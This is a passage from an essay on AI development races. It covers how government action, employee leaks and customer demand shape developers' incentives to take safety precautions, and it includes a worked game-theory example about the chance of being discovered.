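Governments can change a company's payoffs or take the decision away from it. The US government did the latter when it forced two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days. Ordinary penalties are much weaker. California's maximum fine, for example, is trivial compared with OpenAI's computing budget. Governments can also push developers to move faster, and Axios reports that American policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead.

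Employees make secrets harder to keep, as the leaks about testing times show. A developer that wanted to cheat on a joint limit would have to deceive its own researchers or rely on their silence. In the repeated-game models, the risk of a leak would shorten the time before rivals found out.

Safety can also help sell a product. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* models this by giving customers some chance of discovering that a company has ignored precautions, in which case the company earns nothing from the market that round. Suppose an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as its one careful rival and so wins 60% of the market instead of 50%. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the final prize, the company would earn more on average by taking precautions once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six.

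Felstead also accepts that safety may be profitable for companies if their customers demand it or if the companies fear costly regulation. Customer demand may have contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example. But customers lose nothing directly when a model helps a stranger design a weapon, and few of them could tell beforehand which company's model was more likely to do so.
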